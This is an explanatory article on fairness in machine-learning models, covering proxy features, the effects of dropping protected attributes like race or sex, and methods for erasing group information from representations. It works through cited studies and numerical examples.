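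In the loan example, the lender makes 500 loans and earns $50,000 when it uses the district. Without the district, it can't tell applicants apart, so everyone gets a score of 70%. It approves them all, which closes the gap between the groups, but a loan with a 70% chance of repayment earns nothing on average, so the lender can expect no profit.

This calculation relies on the lender's records. If the South branch's strict record-keeping is the only reason for its lower recorded repayment rate, lending to everyone would actually earn $100,000. So before a lender accepts that removing a proxy reduces accuracy, it needs to know whether the label is a good measure of repayment.

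### Which features count as proxies?

Many features correlate at least slightly with race or sex, so a rule against proxies needs a way to pick out the ones that matter. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, reports that programmers have no agreed definition of a proxy, and argues that choosing one is a political and moral decision. Commonly suspected proxies such as postcode may correlate less closely with race than online purchases or location data do.

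Two cases help to compare the definitions: a lender's use of postcode, and a hiring model that marked down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, two American women's colleges. The hiring case comes from *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, a draft paper by the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2025).

**Correlation.** The simplest definition counts a feature as a proxy if it correlates strongly enough with the protected attribute. This works for the lender's district, whose correlation with group is 0.6 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, but it works badly for the women's colleges. In a pool with equal numbers of men and women, where one woman in 1,000 attended a women's college and no man did, the correlation between attendance and sex is only about 0.02, even though attendance reveals an attendee's sex with certainty. A threshold low enough to catch the colleges would also catch a great many harmless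 features.

The law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz proposed in 2020 that a feature is a proxy when it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. One test is whether the feature still improves the prediction once the attribute is known. Their example is an insurer that may not use genetic information, but whose model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership is a proxy because it predicts insurance claims only by revealing who is likely to have the disease.

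Hellman objects that this definition misses postcode, which also predicts repayment through wealth and income. In the loan example, district still predicts repayment when the group is known, so it would not count as a proxy, even though using it produces the whole gap in approvals. The definition works better for the women's colleges, at least if the model learned from managers who disfavoured all women equally. Wellesley graduates would then have done no worse than other women, and knowing the college would not improve the model's predictions once it had each applicant's sex.

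In later work, which Hellman discusses, Johnson moved from a statistical definition of a proxy to one based on history. A feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against the protected group. Johnson does not require a present-day correlation. Postcode plausibly qualifies, because discrimination helped determine where people of different races live. So do the women's colleges, which exist largely because other colleges once excluded women. But the definition probably leaves out the Facebook group, since people with a genetic disease would seek each other out even in a society that had never mistreated them.

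**Intention.** Under US constitutional law, the test is why someone chose the feature. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for state jobs when almost 98% of veterans were men. It held that the preference was sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of that effect. A model has no such purposes, so on this view machine learning would almost never involve proxies unless a person deliberately put them there.

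Hellman thinks people use the word in all these ways, and that the word alone can't settle which definition is right. In Hellman's view, people want to know when to treat a decision based on the feature as if it were based on the protected attribute. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes and not others. Hellman holds that discrimination depends on what caused the treatment, whatever anyone's reasons were, and that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on either basis is especially likely to demean them. On this account, a feature counts if the attribute is among its causes and using the feature sends a message similar to that of using the attribute.

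Attendance at a women's college is clearly a proxy for gender, because rejecting Wellesley graduates expresses much the same thing as rejecting women. Postcode is less clearly a proxy for race, but plausibly counts as one because people associate it with the history of redlining. A university that favours applicants whose parents did not attend college is not using a proxy for race in this sense, even if it does so to admit more Black and Latino students.

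| What makes a feature a proxy | Postcode in lending | Women's college in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Strong correlation with the attribute | Yes, where areas are segregated | No, because few women attended one |
| Predictive power that comes only from that correlation | No | Yes, if past managers disfavoured all women equally |
| A history of discrimination | Plausibly | Plausibly |
| Somebody's intention | Not without a deliberate choice | Not without a deliberate choice |
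| Similar social meaning (Hellman) | Plausibly, but a close case | Yes |

Prince and Schwarcz's definition is the easiest to test on data, but it leaves out features that disadvantage a group through poverty or segregation. Hellman's covers both examples, but it relies on contested views about discrimination that the paper does not defend. It is also hard to apply to redundant encoding, because a combination of 100 shopping habits has no obvious social meaning.

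Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, consider this kind of combination in criminal sentencing. They define a perfect proxy for race as a set of features that captures the whole correlation between race and recorded reoffending, so that adding race would change nobody's risk classification. A perfect proxy need not reveal everyone's group. The lender's district is a perfect proxy because adding the group would change no score.

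If discrimination is wrong because of how it distributes harm between groups, then using a perfect proxy for race is as wrong as using race itself, since a tool that uses either one classifies everyone in the same way. If discrimination is wrong because of the message it sends, Davies and Douglas think the wrongness of using the proxy depends on what people know. They imagine that the residents of Springfield hate everyone from the neighbouring town of Shelbyville, which none of them has ever visited. The residents then learn that everyone in Springfield is white and everyone in Shelbyville is Black, partly because racism drove Black residents out of Springfield generations ago. If they go on shunning Shelbyville, their behaviour plausibly comes to express contempt for Black people, although it has not changed. Likewise, a sentencing tool could take on a racist meaning once people widely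 know that it contains a perfect proxy for race. This gives Hellman's approach a way to deal with obscure combinations of features, but it has the odd result that a secret proxy is less demeaning than a known one.

Davies and Douglas conclude that withholding race may do nothing to reduce the wrong if a tool learns a perfect proxy. An imperfect proxy is not always better. Suppose members of a group are poorer than average, which makes them more likely to reoffend, but also have stronger family ties, which makes them less likely to. A tool that measures only poverty and isn't given race will overestimate their risk. If it were given race, it could correct for the unmeasured family ties by giving group members lower scores.

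## What happens when the protected attribute is dropped?

Researchers have found that removing race or sex from a model's inputs can widen the gap between groups, narrow it or leave it unchanged. The result depends largely on whether members of the disadvantaged group do better or worse than other people with the same features, and on how well those features predict group membership.

### How other features take over the group's weight

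Suppose each person's outcome is y = 2x − 3a, where x is a feature, such as years of experience, and a is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. Members of group B do 3 points worse than members of group A with the same x. Linear regression picks the weights that minimize squared error, so an aware model fitted this way will have the weights 2 for x and −3 for a.

Now suppose the groups are the same size, x has a variance of 1 within each of them, and group A's average x is one unit higher. People with a higher x are then less likely to belong to group B, and on average a falls by 0.2 for each unit of x. So a = c − 0.2x + v, where c is a constant and v is the part of group membership that x cannot predict. Substituting this into the outcome gives

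y = 2x − 3(c − 0.2x + v) = 2.6x − 3c − 3v.

A blind model has no access to v, so the best it can do is to put a weight of 2.6 on x. The extra 0.6 is part of the group penalty, which x now carries. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and the general rule is

weight on x without a = weight on x with a + (weight on a × change in a per unit of x).

The extra weight affects everyone with a low x, including members of group A.

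With the attribute, the gap between the groups' average scores is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5 points. Without it, the gap is 2.6 × 1 = 2.6 points, so 0.6 points, or 20%, of the 3-point penalty remains. That 20% is also the share of the variation in group membership that x explains (R²). The two match because, in a linear regression with any number of features, the blind model's gap in average scores equals the gap due to the features plus R² times the group penalty. If the features predict group membership almost perfectly, as 100 independent shopping habits would, R² is close to 1 and dropping the attribute removes almost none of the penalty.

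The sign of the group's weight matters just as much. The table uses the same two groups and varies only how members of group B compare with members of group A who have the same x.

| At the same x, members of group B do | Outcome | Gap in average scores with the attribute | Weight on x without it | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points worse | 2x − 3a | 5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Equally well | 2x | 2 | 2 | 2 |
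| 1 point better | 2x + a | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

In the last row, members of group B do better than their x alone would predict, and an aware model adjusts its predictions upward to account for this. A blind model omits most of this adjustment, and the gap nearly doubles.

A negative weight on a group does not mean that belonging to the group causes worse outcomes. When Virginia's sentencing commission built a tool to predict reoffending, it found that race was highly predictive but left it out, reasoning that race was "standing in" for things that are hard to measure, such as economic deprivation and poor schools. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) reports this decision in a survey of American risk-assessment tools, which found that every commonly used tool excluded race.

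### Training with the attribute and predicting without it

In the first row of the table, the blind model still deducts 0.6 points per unit of x because x partly predicts a person's group. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a way to remove this deduction. The developer first trains the model with the group attribute a, so that x gets its proper weight of 2 and a gets −3. The developer then scores everyone using the same value of a, usually the average. In the example the average is 0.5, so the score is 2x − 1.5. Two people with the same x get the same score whatever their group, and x no longer acts as a proxy for group.

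The method reduces the gap to 2 points in the first row. In the last row, it raises the gap to 2 points, compared with 1 point with the attribute and 1.8 points without it. The method removes any credit the model gives a group as well as any penalty, so it helps a disadvantaged group only if the group's weight counts against it.

Pope and Sydnor tried the method on data from the Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system, which American states use to select unemployed people for help in finding work. The method preserves more accuracy than banning every contentious feature, because the model can still use whatever a feature such as postcode predicts among people of the same race. Prince and Schwarcz list a legal duty to use models of this general kind among the possible remedies for proxy discrimination.

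Yang and Dobbie tested the method on criminal cases in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. Their sample contained 264,379 cases in which a Black or white man was released before trial, and their models predicted whether he would miss a court date. The models used 11 features similar to those in the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that at least 40 American jurisdictions had adopted by 2020. The features included age, current charges, past convictions and past failures to appear, and all 11 correlated with race. Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than white defendants with the same features.

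When Yang and Dobbie dropped race, some of its weight shifted to other features. For example, 12% of the white defendants faced a drink-driving charge, compared with 4% of the Black defendants. Such a charge lowered a defendant's predicted risk by 6.4 points in the model that used race and by 7.2 points in the model that didn't. The reduction was larger without race because defendants with that charge were more likely to be white.

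The researchers then simulated a city that releases the 50% or 70% of defendants with the lowest predicted risk. Black men made up 76% of the sample.

| Model | Black share of those released (50% released) | Missed court (50% released) | Black share of those released (70% released) | Missed court (70% released) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With race | 63.6% | 8.35% | 69.0% | 10.13% |
| Without race | 69.5% | 8.38% | 71.8% | 10.20% |
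| Pope and Sydnor's method | 70.4% | 8.40% | 72.2% | 10.23% |
| Trained on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% | 71.8% | 10.29% |

The model in the last row is Yang and Dobbie's alternative. It learns how each feature relates to risk among white defendants and applies the same weights to everyone. Their reasoning is that biased policing may have distorted Black defendants' criminal records more than white defendants'.

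Yang and Dobbie present these results as a case against simply excluding race, but excluding race accounted for most of the change. When the city released half of the defendants, Pope and Sydnor's method raised the Black share of those released by 6.8 points compared with the aware model, and 5.9 of those points came from dropping race. The arithmetic above suggests that the 11 features predicted race only weakly, so little of the group penalty remained for the method to remove. Still, the court system is large enough that, by the researchers' rough estimate, the method would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years than the blind model, with only 76 more missed court dates in total.

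The simulation covers only defendants whom judges released, so it has the selective labels problem. If the judges applied different standards to Black and white defendants, the weights could be wrong.

### When the gap stays

Dropping the protected attribute changes nothing if the model gave it no weight. This is the case in the loan example, because the two groups repay at the same rate within each district. A gap between the groups also remains when the other features encode the group so well that a model without the attribute can reproduce its effect from them.

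Amazon's experimental recruitment program is the best-known example of a model that penalised women without being given applicants' sex. Reuters reported in October 2018 that the program rated job applicants from one to five stars. It had learned from ten years of CVs sent to Amazon, mostly by men. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the program neutral towards these terms, but this did not guarantee that it would not sort candidates by sex in other ways. Amazon eventually disbanded the team. It never published a comparison with a version that received each applicant's sex, so outsiders cannot tell whether leaving it out made any difference.

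Developers sometimes check whether an attribute matters by looking at accuracy. Yang and Dobbie describe researchers who built a tool to predict violence by psychiatric patients and removed race to avoid any suspicion of racial profiling. The researchers reported that accuracy hardly changed, but the tool may have classified different patients as dangerous. In the New York simulation, dropping race raised the rate of missed court dates by only 0.03 percentage points but changed the Black share of released defendants by almost 6 points. Developers therefore have to measure the gap between groups directly to find out whether it has changed.

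### When the gap grows

A model blind to the protected attribute can widen a gap when members of the disadvantaged group do better than their other features suggest. Reid and O'Callaghan, in *Ignorance isn't bliss*, built a simple artificial example for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. An employer has data on applicants' experience and gender and wants to predict who is suitable. Men make up 66% of the applicants and have more experience on average. But many suitable women have less experience than equally suitable men, perhaps because they took time off to raise children.

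A logistic regression, a common type of model that predicts probabilities, was 77% accurate with both features, and women made up 27% of the applicants it selected. Dropping gender lowered accuracy to 74% and women's share to 17%. A woman's chance of being selected fell from about 72% of a man's to about 40%.

The aware model had given men a negative weight, which offset their greater experience. Without that correction, the blind model treated a woman with five years of experience like a man with the same experience, although in these data she was more likely to be suitable. It therefore passed over suitable women and selected unsuitable men. Reid and O'Callaghan designed the data, so their example proves that the effect is possible but does not measure how common it is. They write that dropping an attribute can help or hurt.

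Risk scores in criminal justice provide a more realistic case. Yang and Dobbie point out that women are less likely than otherwise similar men to miss court or be rearrested before trial. Suppose that 80% of defendants with a certain record are men, and that 50% of these men and 35% of the women would be rearrested. A tool that ignores sex will give all of them a score of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 35% = 47%. This understates the men's risk by 3 percentage points and overstates the women's by 12.

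If a judge detains everyone with a score of at least 45%, she will jail these women if she uses the blind tool and release them if she uses an aware one. The blind tool looks more equal in detention rates because it treats both sexes alike, but it is less well calibrated, since a score of 47% means a 35% chance of rearrest for a woman and a 50% chance for a man. Among existing tools, the Public Safety Assessment leaves out sex, while Virginia's sentencing tool and the widely used COMPAS system include it.

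*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) makes a broader argument against blind models. It says that a college that wants a fairer intake should still predict as accurately as it can, using race if race helps. The college should then pursue fairness in how it uses the predictions, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. The paper uses college admissions data to show that including race can improve both equity and efficiency.

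Part of the reason is the aggregation problem, in which a rule that suits the majority fails a minority. Imagine a college where admission tests predict success well in the larger group A, but school grades predict it better in group B. Of 100 applicants from group B, 50 have good grades. Half of the applicants with good grades did well in the test, as did half of the others. Whatever their test results, 80% of those with good grades would graduate, compared with 40% of the others. The college has 50 places for group B.

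A blind model learns mostly from group A, so it ranks everyone by the test. It would fill group B's 50 places with 25 applicants who have good grades and 25 who do not, and 0.8 × 25 + 0.4 × 25 = 30 of them would graduate. An aware model would rank group B's applicants by grades and admit the 50 who have good grades, of whom 0.8 × 50 = 40 would graduate. The college would admit the same number of people from group B, and ten more of them would graduate.

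The argument depends on how the college uses the predictions. In this example it reserves places for group B, which American colleges generally cannot do after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions. If a college instead applies a single threshold to an aware model's scores, a negative weight on group B can keep more of its members out. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the decision-maker can choose its thresholds freely, so their conclusion does not follow where law or policy requires one threshold for everyone.

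### When the gap shrinks

Many real systems apply one threshold, and in several large data sets, dropping the attribute narrowed the gap in their decisions at little cost. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, explain this result with particular attention to logistic regression. This kind of model adds up a person's weighted features to get a total z, then turns z into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

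σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

An aware model has one weight for the protected attribute, which shifts z by the same amount for every member of the group. How much this changes a member's probability depends on the starting probability p. A small shift in z changes p by about p(1 − p) times the size of the shift. That factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%.

For instance, suppose a model gives someone in group A a probability of 95%, and someone in group B with the same other features 90%. These probabilities correspond to z = 2.94 and z = 2.20, so being in group B lowers z by about 0.75. A person in group B with a probability of exactly 50%, or z = 0, would therefore have z = 0.75 in group A, a probability of 68%. The difference is 5 points between two very strong candidates but 18 points at the 50% threshold, where it can change the decision. The model would accept someone in group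 A with a probability between 50% and 68% but reject someone in group B with the same other features.

The model cannot make the group's weight smaller near the threshold and larger elsewhere, even if that would fit the data better. Höltgen and Oliver illustrate the consequences with New York census records. They trained models to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The unaware version used only education, and the aware version also used sex.

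| | With sex | Without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Education needed for a positive prediction | Associate's degree for men, master's degree for women | Bachelor's degree for everyone |
| Men with a positive prediction | 47.7% | 38.9% |
| Women with a positive prediction | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| Accuracy | 70.0% | 69.9% |

Dropping sex from the model turned a gap of 26.5 points in men's favour into a gap of 6 points in women's favour, because more of the women had advanced degrees. Part of the original gap was an error, since the aware model had overestimated men's chances near the threshold and underestimated women's. The blind model instead slightly overestimated women's incomes. Which error is worse depends on the use. A landlord who chose tenants with the blind model would accept more women, but a bank that used it to set loan sizes might lend some women too much.

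Accuracy hardly changed because the decisions that flipped were near the threshold. If 45 of 100 people with certain features earn enough, a model that predicts none of them do makes 45 mistakes, and one that predicts all of them do makes 55. Reversing all 100 decisions adds only ten mistakes. Two models can therefore make different decisions about many people near the threshold and still be about equally accurate, which researchers call model multiplicity.

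Höltgen and Oliver then ran larger tests with more features. Two data sets came from the US census, one with 1.7 million records for predicting whether people earn at least $50,000 and one with 3.2 million for predicting whether they have a job. The third covered 69,372 unemployed people in German-speaking parts of Switzerland, and the models predicted whether they would work for at least six months of the next two years. Höltgen and Oliver compared aware and blind versions of the models for sex and race in the American data and for gender and citizenship in the Swiss data. They used logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible method that combines hundreds of small decision trees.

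When the attribute was dropped, the model's accuracy never fell by as much as 1%, and sometimes it rose. The gap in positive predictions shrank by 15% to 80%. For sex, the largest reductions were about 80%, with logistic regression on the income data and with boosted trees on the employment data. For race, the gap shrank by around 20%. This may be because education, occupation and the other census features account for more of the racial gap in income and employment than of the gap between men and women, leaving less for the race variable to add.

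These results fit the first row of the earlier table because the models gave the disadvantaged group a negative weight, and the other features reproduced only part of its effect. In the income data, the share of men who earned at least $50,000 was 15 percentage points higher than the share of women, but the gap in the aware logistic regression's positive predictions was much larger. This is evidence against the common defence that aware models merely reflect differences in the data.

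The census dataset is large, so the effect is unlikely to come from having too few records. But Höltgen and Oliver measured fairness by comparing rates of positive predictions, and a blind model that does well on that measure can still be badly calibrated for one group, as in the New York example.

### Austria's job-seeker scores

Höltgen and Oliver also examined a dispute over a model that Austria's employment service, the AMS, developed to sort unemployed people by their risk of long-term unemployment. The AMS planned to offer expensive job training only to people at medium risk. The designers assumed that people at low risk would find work without it and that people at high risk would gain too little from it.

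The published version of the model was a logistic regression with gender as an input. It gave women a weight of −0.14 and added a penalty for caring responsibilities that applied only to women. As a result, the model put 5% of women in the high-risk group, compared with 3% of men. Critics accused the AMS of reinforcing discrimination. Defenders replied that the model reflected people's real chances on the labour market as closely as possible. The controversy led to several revisions and delays, and the AMS had still not put the system into use when Höltgen and Oliver wrote about it in 2025.

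The researchers did not have the Austrian records, so they reconstructed the system with the Swiss data. They fitted models to predict whether someone would work for at least six of the next 24 months, as the AMS had done, and excluded people from job training if their predicted chance was below 25%. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data.

| Model | Men excluded | Women excluded | Average gap (points) | AUC |
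|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression without gender | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.2 | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees without gender | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 | 0.697 |

With boosted trees, dropping gender cut the gap from 4.4 percentage points to 1.6, mostly because the model excluded fewer women. AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people, fell by only 0.003. Boosted trees have no single fixed weight for gender, so the S-shaped curve cannot fully explain the gap. Even a flexible model can use gender in a way that widens a gap while barely improving its ranking.

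The Swiss features differ from the Austrian ones, so these figures do not show how much the AMS could have narrowed its own gap. They also do not settle whether the policy was sensible, because if training helps high-risk people more than the designers assumed, a model that excludes men and women equally would still turn away the wrong people. But the experiment does undermine the claim that including gender was simply realistic, since a model without it predicted almost as well.

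### When is it better to keep the attribute?

Höltgen and Oliver do not recommend dropping protected attributes by default, and they say doing so is not enough to make a system fair. They did not compare dropping attributes with other fixes, such as adjusting the threshold for each group. They advise developers to test systems with and without the protected attributes where possible, and mention health care as a field where the benefits of keeping an attribute may outweigh the harms.

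Patients usually want a correct prediction, because both a missed disease and an unnecessary treatment can do harm, whereas job and loan applicants want a favourable decision even if the model overestimates them. Suppose that, among people of the same age and weight, 2% of group A and 4% of group B have a disease, and doctors offer a test to anyone whose risk is at least 3%. If group B makes up 20% of these people, a model that ignores group membership gives everyone a risk of 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 4% = 2.4%. Nobody is offered the test, which leaves group B worse off than if the model had used group membership, since their 4% risk is above the threshold.

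But the harm may be smaller than it looks. If 3% is the risk at which the test's benefits just outweigh its drawbacks, someone with a 4% risk gains only a little from being tested. Höltgen and Oliver cite diabetes screening research by Coots and colleagues to argue that a loss of accuracy need not mean a loss of benefit. The case for keeping the attribute is therefore strongest when people with the same other features have very different risks depending on their group, or when a missed diagnosis is much worse than an unnecessary test.

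*Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) makes a more general case for keeping protected attributes. The team, from the Italian bank UniCredit, the Università Cattolica in Milan and the research centre Cetif, argues that developers should first train a model on all potentially relevant variables, including sensitive ones. Developers who discard variables at the start may miss patterns that apply only to a minority, and will find it harder to check how the model treats different groups.

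Danesi and colleagues support this with a mathematical framework and a review of 33 papers. Some of their examples, which concern proxies such as postcode, are good evidence that dropping an attribute can fail, but they do not show that a model that used race would have treated the group better. In Höltgen and Oliver's tests, keeping the attribute widened the gap.

The two positions are compatible in practice, because Danesi and colleagues recommend using the full set of variables in an initial training phase, and a developer can still deploy a blind model afterwards. An employer or lender that never records race or sex cannot make this comparison, so it can only guess whether its blind model has narrowed the gap, as in the Swiss data, or widened it, as in Reid and O'Callaghan's example.

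## Can group information be erased inside the model?

A blind model can still infer people's groups from their other features, so some researchers change the model's representation as well as dropping the sensitive attribute. The representation is the list of numbers the model computes from each person's features before making a prediction. If those numbers contain no information about the person's group, the part of the model that makes the prediction cannot use group membership.

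Researchers call this fair representation learning. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) point out in *KINDER* that developers often reuse one representation for tasks they did not foresee, and that a fairness constraint designed for one task may not carry over to another. Part of the appeal of erasing group information from the representation is that, if it worked, it would cover all of these tasks.

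### How a probe tests a representation

To test whether a representation reveals a person's group, researchers train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the group from the representation alone. When there are two groups of the same size, a probe that is right half the time does no better than guessing. If it is right more often than that on people who were not in its training data, the representation contains information about the group.

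*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) describes a model trained to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, using data balanced so that the race of each tweet's author was unrelated to the answer. The model still picked up information about race from the words, and a probe could recover the author's race 64.5% of the time. The race labels were estimates based on the author's location and wording.

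A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because the probe may be too crude to find information that is there. Suppose a representation is a single number, which is 0 for everyone in group A, −1 for half of group B and 1 for the other half. A linear probe, which scores people by a weighted sum of the numbers in their representation, learns to give everyone the same score, because the average is 0 in both groups. A probe that can learn the rule "anything except 0 means group B" identifies everyone's group correctly.

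### Training two networks against each other

Adversarial training builds the probe into the learning process. An encoder turns each person's features into a representation, a predictor uses the representation to predict the outcome, and an adversary uses it to guess the group. The adversary tries to minimize its own error. The encoder and predictor together try to minimize

error in predicting the outcome − λ × adversary's error in guessing the group,

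so the encoder gains whenever the adversary guesses badly. The number λ sets how much this matters compared with predicting the outcome.

Elazar and Goldberg applied this method to their tweet models, and the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50%. They then froze each encoder and trained a new probe on the same tweets, using the same design as the adversary.

| What the model predicted | Attribute | Probe's accuracy after ordinary training | Probe's accuracy after adversarial training |
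|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative tweet | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's failure suggested. One likely reason is that the encoder only has to defeat an adversary that is still learning, whereas the new probe was trained after the encoder was finished. Larger adversaries, higher values of λ and the use of several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all the information.

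In a popular variant called adversarial debiasing, the adversary sees only the final prediction. In *Assessing the Role of Sensitive Attributes in Adversarial Debiasing*, Minatel, Parmezan and colleagues tested this method on 23 data sets, with and without the protected attribute among the predictor's inputs. For accuracy and each of three fairness measures, leaving the attribute out gave better average results on at least 17 data sets. They did not compare the method with ordinary training, so the experiment supports dropping the attribute when using adversarial debiasing but does not show how much the adversary helped.

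Making predictions more equal can increase the group information inside a network. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to satisfy demographic parity, and found that the more strongly they enforced parity, the more accurately they could recover race or gender from the network's internal state. A network can equalize approval rates by predicting who belongs to the disadvantaged group and raising their scores. The researchers closely imitated such a network by giving an ordinary one a second output that predicted the group, then merging the two outputs. They argue that this amounts to disparate treatment and would probably be unlawful in many situations in the United States.

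### Taking gender out of word embeddings

A simpler approach looks for a direction in the representation that corresponds to the group and removes it. Researchers first tried this widely on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. The numbers are learned from text, so words used in similar ways get similar numbers. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that embeddings trained on Google News completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

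Their remedy was to find a gender direction d, roughly the difference between "he" and "she", and subtract each neutral word's component along it:

w′ = w − (w · d)d.

In 2018 Jieyu Zhao and colleagues instead trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in one number, which users could then delete. Both teams reported large reductions in bias, but they measured bias by how far words lay along the gender direction, which is what their methods removed.

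In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) looked for gender elsewhere in the embeddings. They took the 500 words most strongly associated with men and the 500 most strongly associated with women before debiasing, and had a program sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of words in Bolukbasi's debiased embeddings and 85.6% in Zhao's. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the original association for 88.9% of words in Bolukbasi's embeddings and 96.5% in Zhao's, compared with over 98% before debiasing.

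The associations survived because debiasing changed how most words related to "he" and "she" but largely preserved how they related to one another. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". If a program that screens CVs learned to mark down one of these words, it could mark down the others too. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the methods mostly hid the bias.

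### What linear erasure can guarantee

Later methods chose the direction more carefully. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can predict the group better than a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same in every group. This is equivalent to every number in the representation having zero covariance with group membership.

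The proof relies on the fact that a linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation. If the averages are equal, the probe's scores vary only within groups, and under the convex loss functions normally used in training, this variation can't reduce the loss. If the averages differ, putting a small weight on the difference can reduce the loss.

LEACE, the method named in the title, makes the averages equal while changing the representation as little as possible, as measured by squared distance. It replaces each representation x with

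x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average representation and W rescales the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable. P keeps only the part that lies along the difference between the groups' averages, and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. With two groups, this removes a single direction.

The guarantee covers only linear probes. The example with 0, −1 and 1 already meets the condition, so LEACE would leave it unchanged, but a nonlinear probe could identify everyone's group. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

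One test of LEACE used short biographies and a classifier that predicted each person's profession from representations made by the language model BERT. Before erasure, the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates across professions was 0.198. Erasing gender reduced it to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the classifier to the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158. LEACE had made the average representation the same for men and women overall, while the gap compares men and women in the same profession, whose average representations could still differ.

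### Two kinds of invariance

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on this distinction. Here, Z is the representation, G is the group and Y is the outcome.

**Overall invariance** means that the representation Z has the same distribution in every group G, or P(Z | G) = P(Z). The model computes its scores from Z alone, so the scores also have the same distribution in every group. The same share of each group will therefore score above any threshold a lender chooses, which satisfies demographic parity.

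**Invariance within outcomes** requires Z to have the same distribution across groups only among people with the same outcome: P(Z | Y, G) = P(Z | Y). Among applicants who would repay, the same share of each group is then above the threshold, so true positive rates are equal. The same holds among applicants who would default, so false positive rates are also equal. Invariance within outcomes therefore implies equalized odds.

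A useful model cannot have both when base rates differ. Suppose that, in both groups, the average score is s among people who repay and t among people who default. If the base rates are π₁ in group A and π₂ in group B, the groups' average scores differ by

(π₁ − π₂)(s − t).

In the loan example, this is 0.12(s − t). Overall invariance requires it to be zero, which happens only if people who repay score no higher on average than people who default. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this conflict for linear erasure.

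Their work also suggests that the usual requirement, that a probe guess group no better than chance, is too strict. If repayment rates differ by 0.12 between two groups, someone who knew only whether each loan applicant would repay could guess the applicant's group with an AUC of 0.5 + 0.12/2 = 0.56. A perfect credit model would reveal at least that much, so it would fail the test.

Passing such a test can also be misleading. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays used to diagnose a collapsed lung, and treated the presence of a chest tube as private because it reveals past treatment. After they applied LEACE, a probe tested on all patients was worse at detecting tubes than a simple guess based on the diagnosis, but tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their own version of LEACE, which equalizes the averages within each diagnosis, recovered most of the diagnostic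 accuracy that LEACE had lost.

### The cost of equal approval rates

If base rates differ, a model that satisfies demographic parity has to make mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how many at the least. Suppose a lender approves the same share q of both groups. If q is 70% and 76% of group A would repay, the lender must wrongly refuse at least 6% of the group. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between its base rate and q. Adding up the error rates e₁ and e₂ of the two groups gives

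e₁ + e₂ ≥ |π₁ − q| + |q − π₂| ≥ |π₁ − π₂|.

The two error rates in the loan example must therefore sum to at least 76 − 64 = 12 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 6% or more.

A lender who knew exactly who would repay could approve 380 people in group A and 320 in group B without a mistake, which would also satisfy equalized odds. To achieve demographic parity, it might instead approve 350 in each group, refusing 30 people in group A who would repay and accepting 30 in group B who would default. Each group's error rate would then be 6%, or 30 of 500 applicants. This would violate equalized odds, because everyone in group B who would repay would get a loan, but 30 such people in group A would not.

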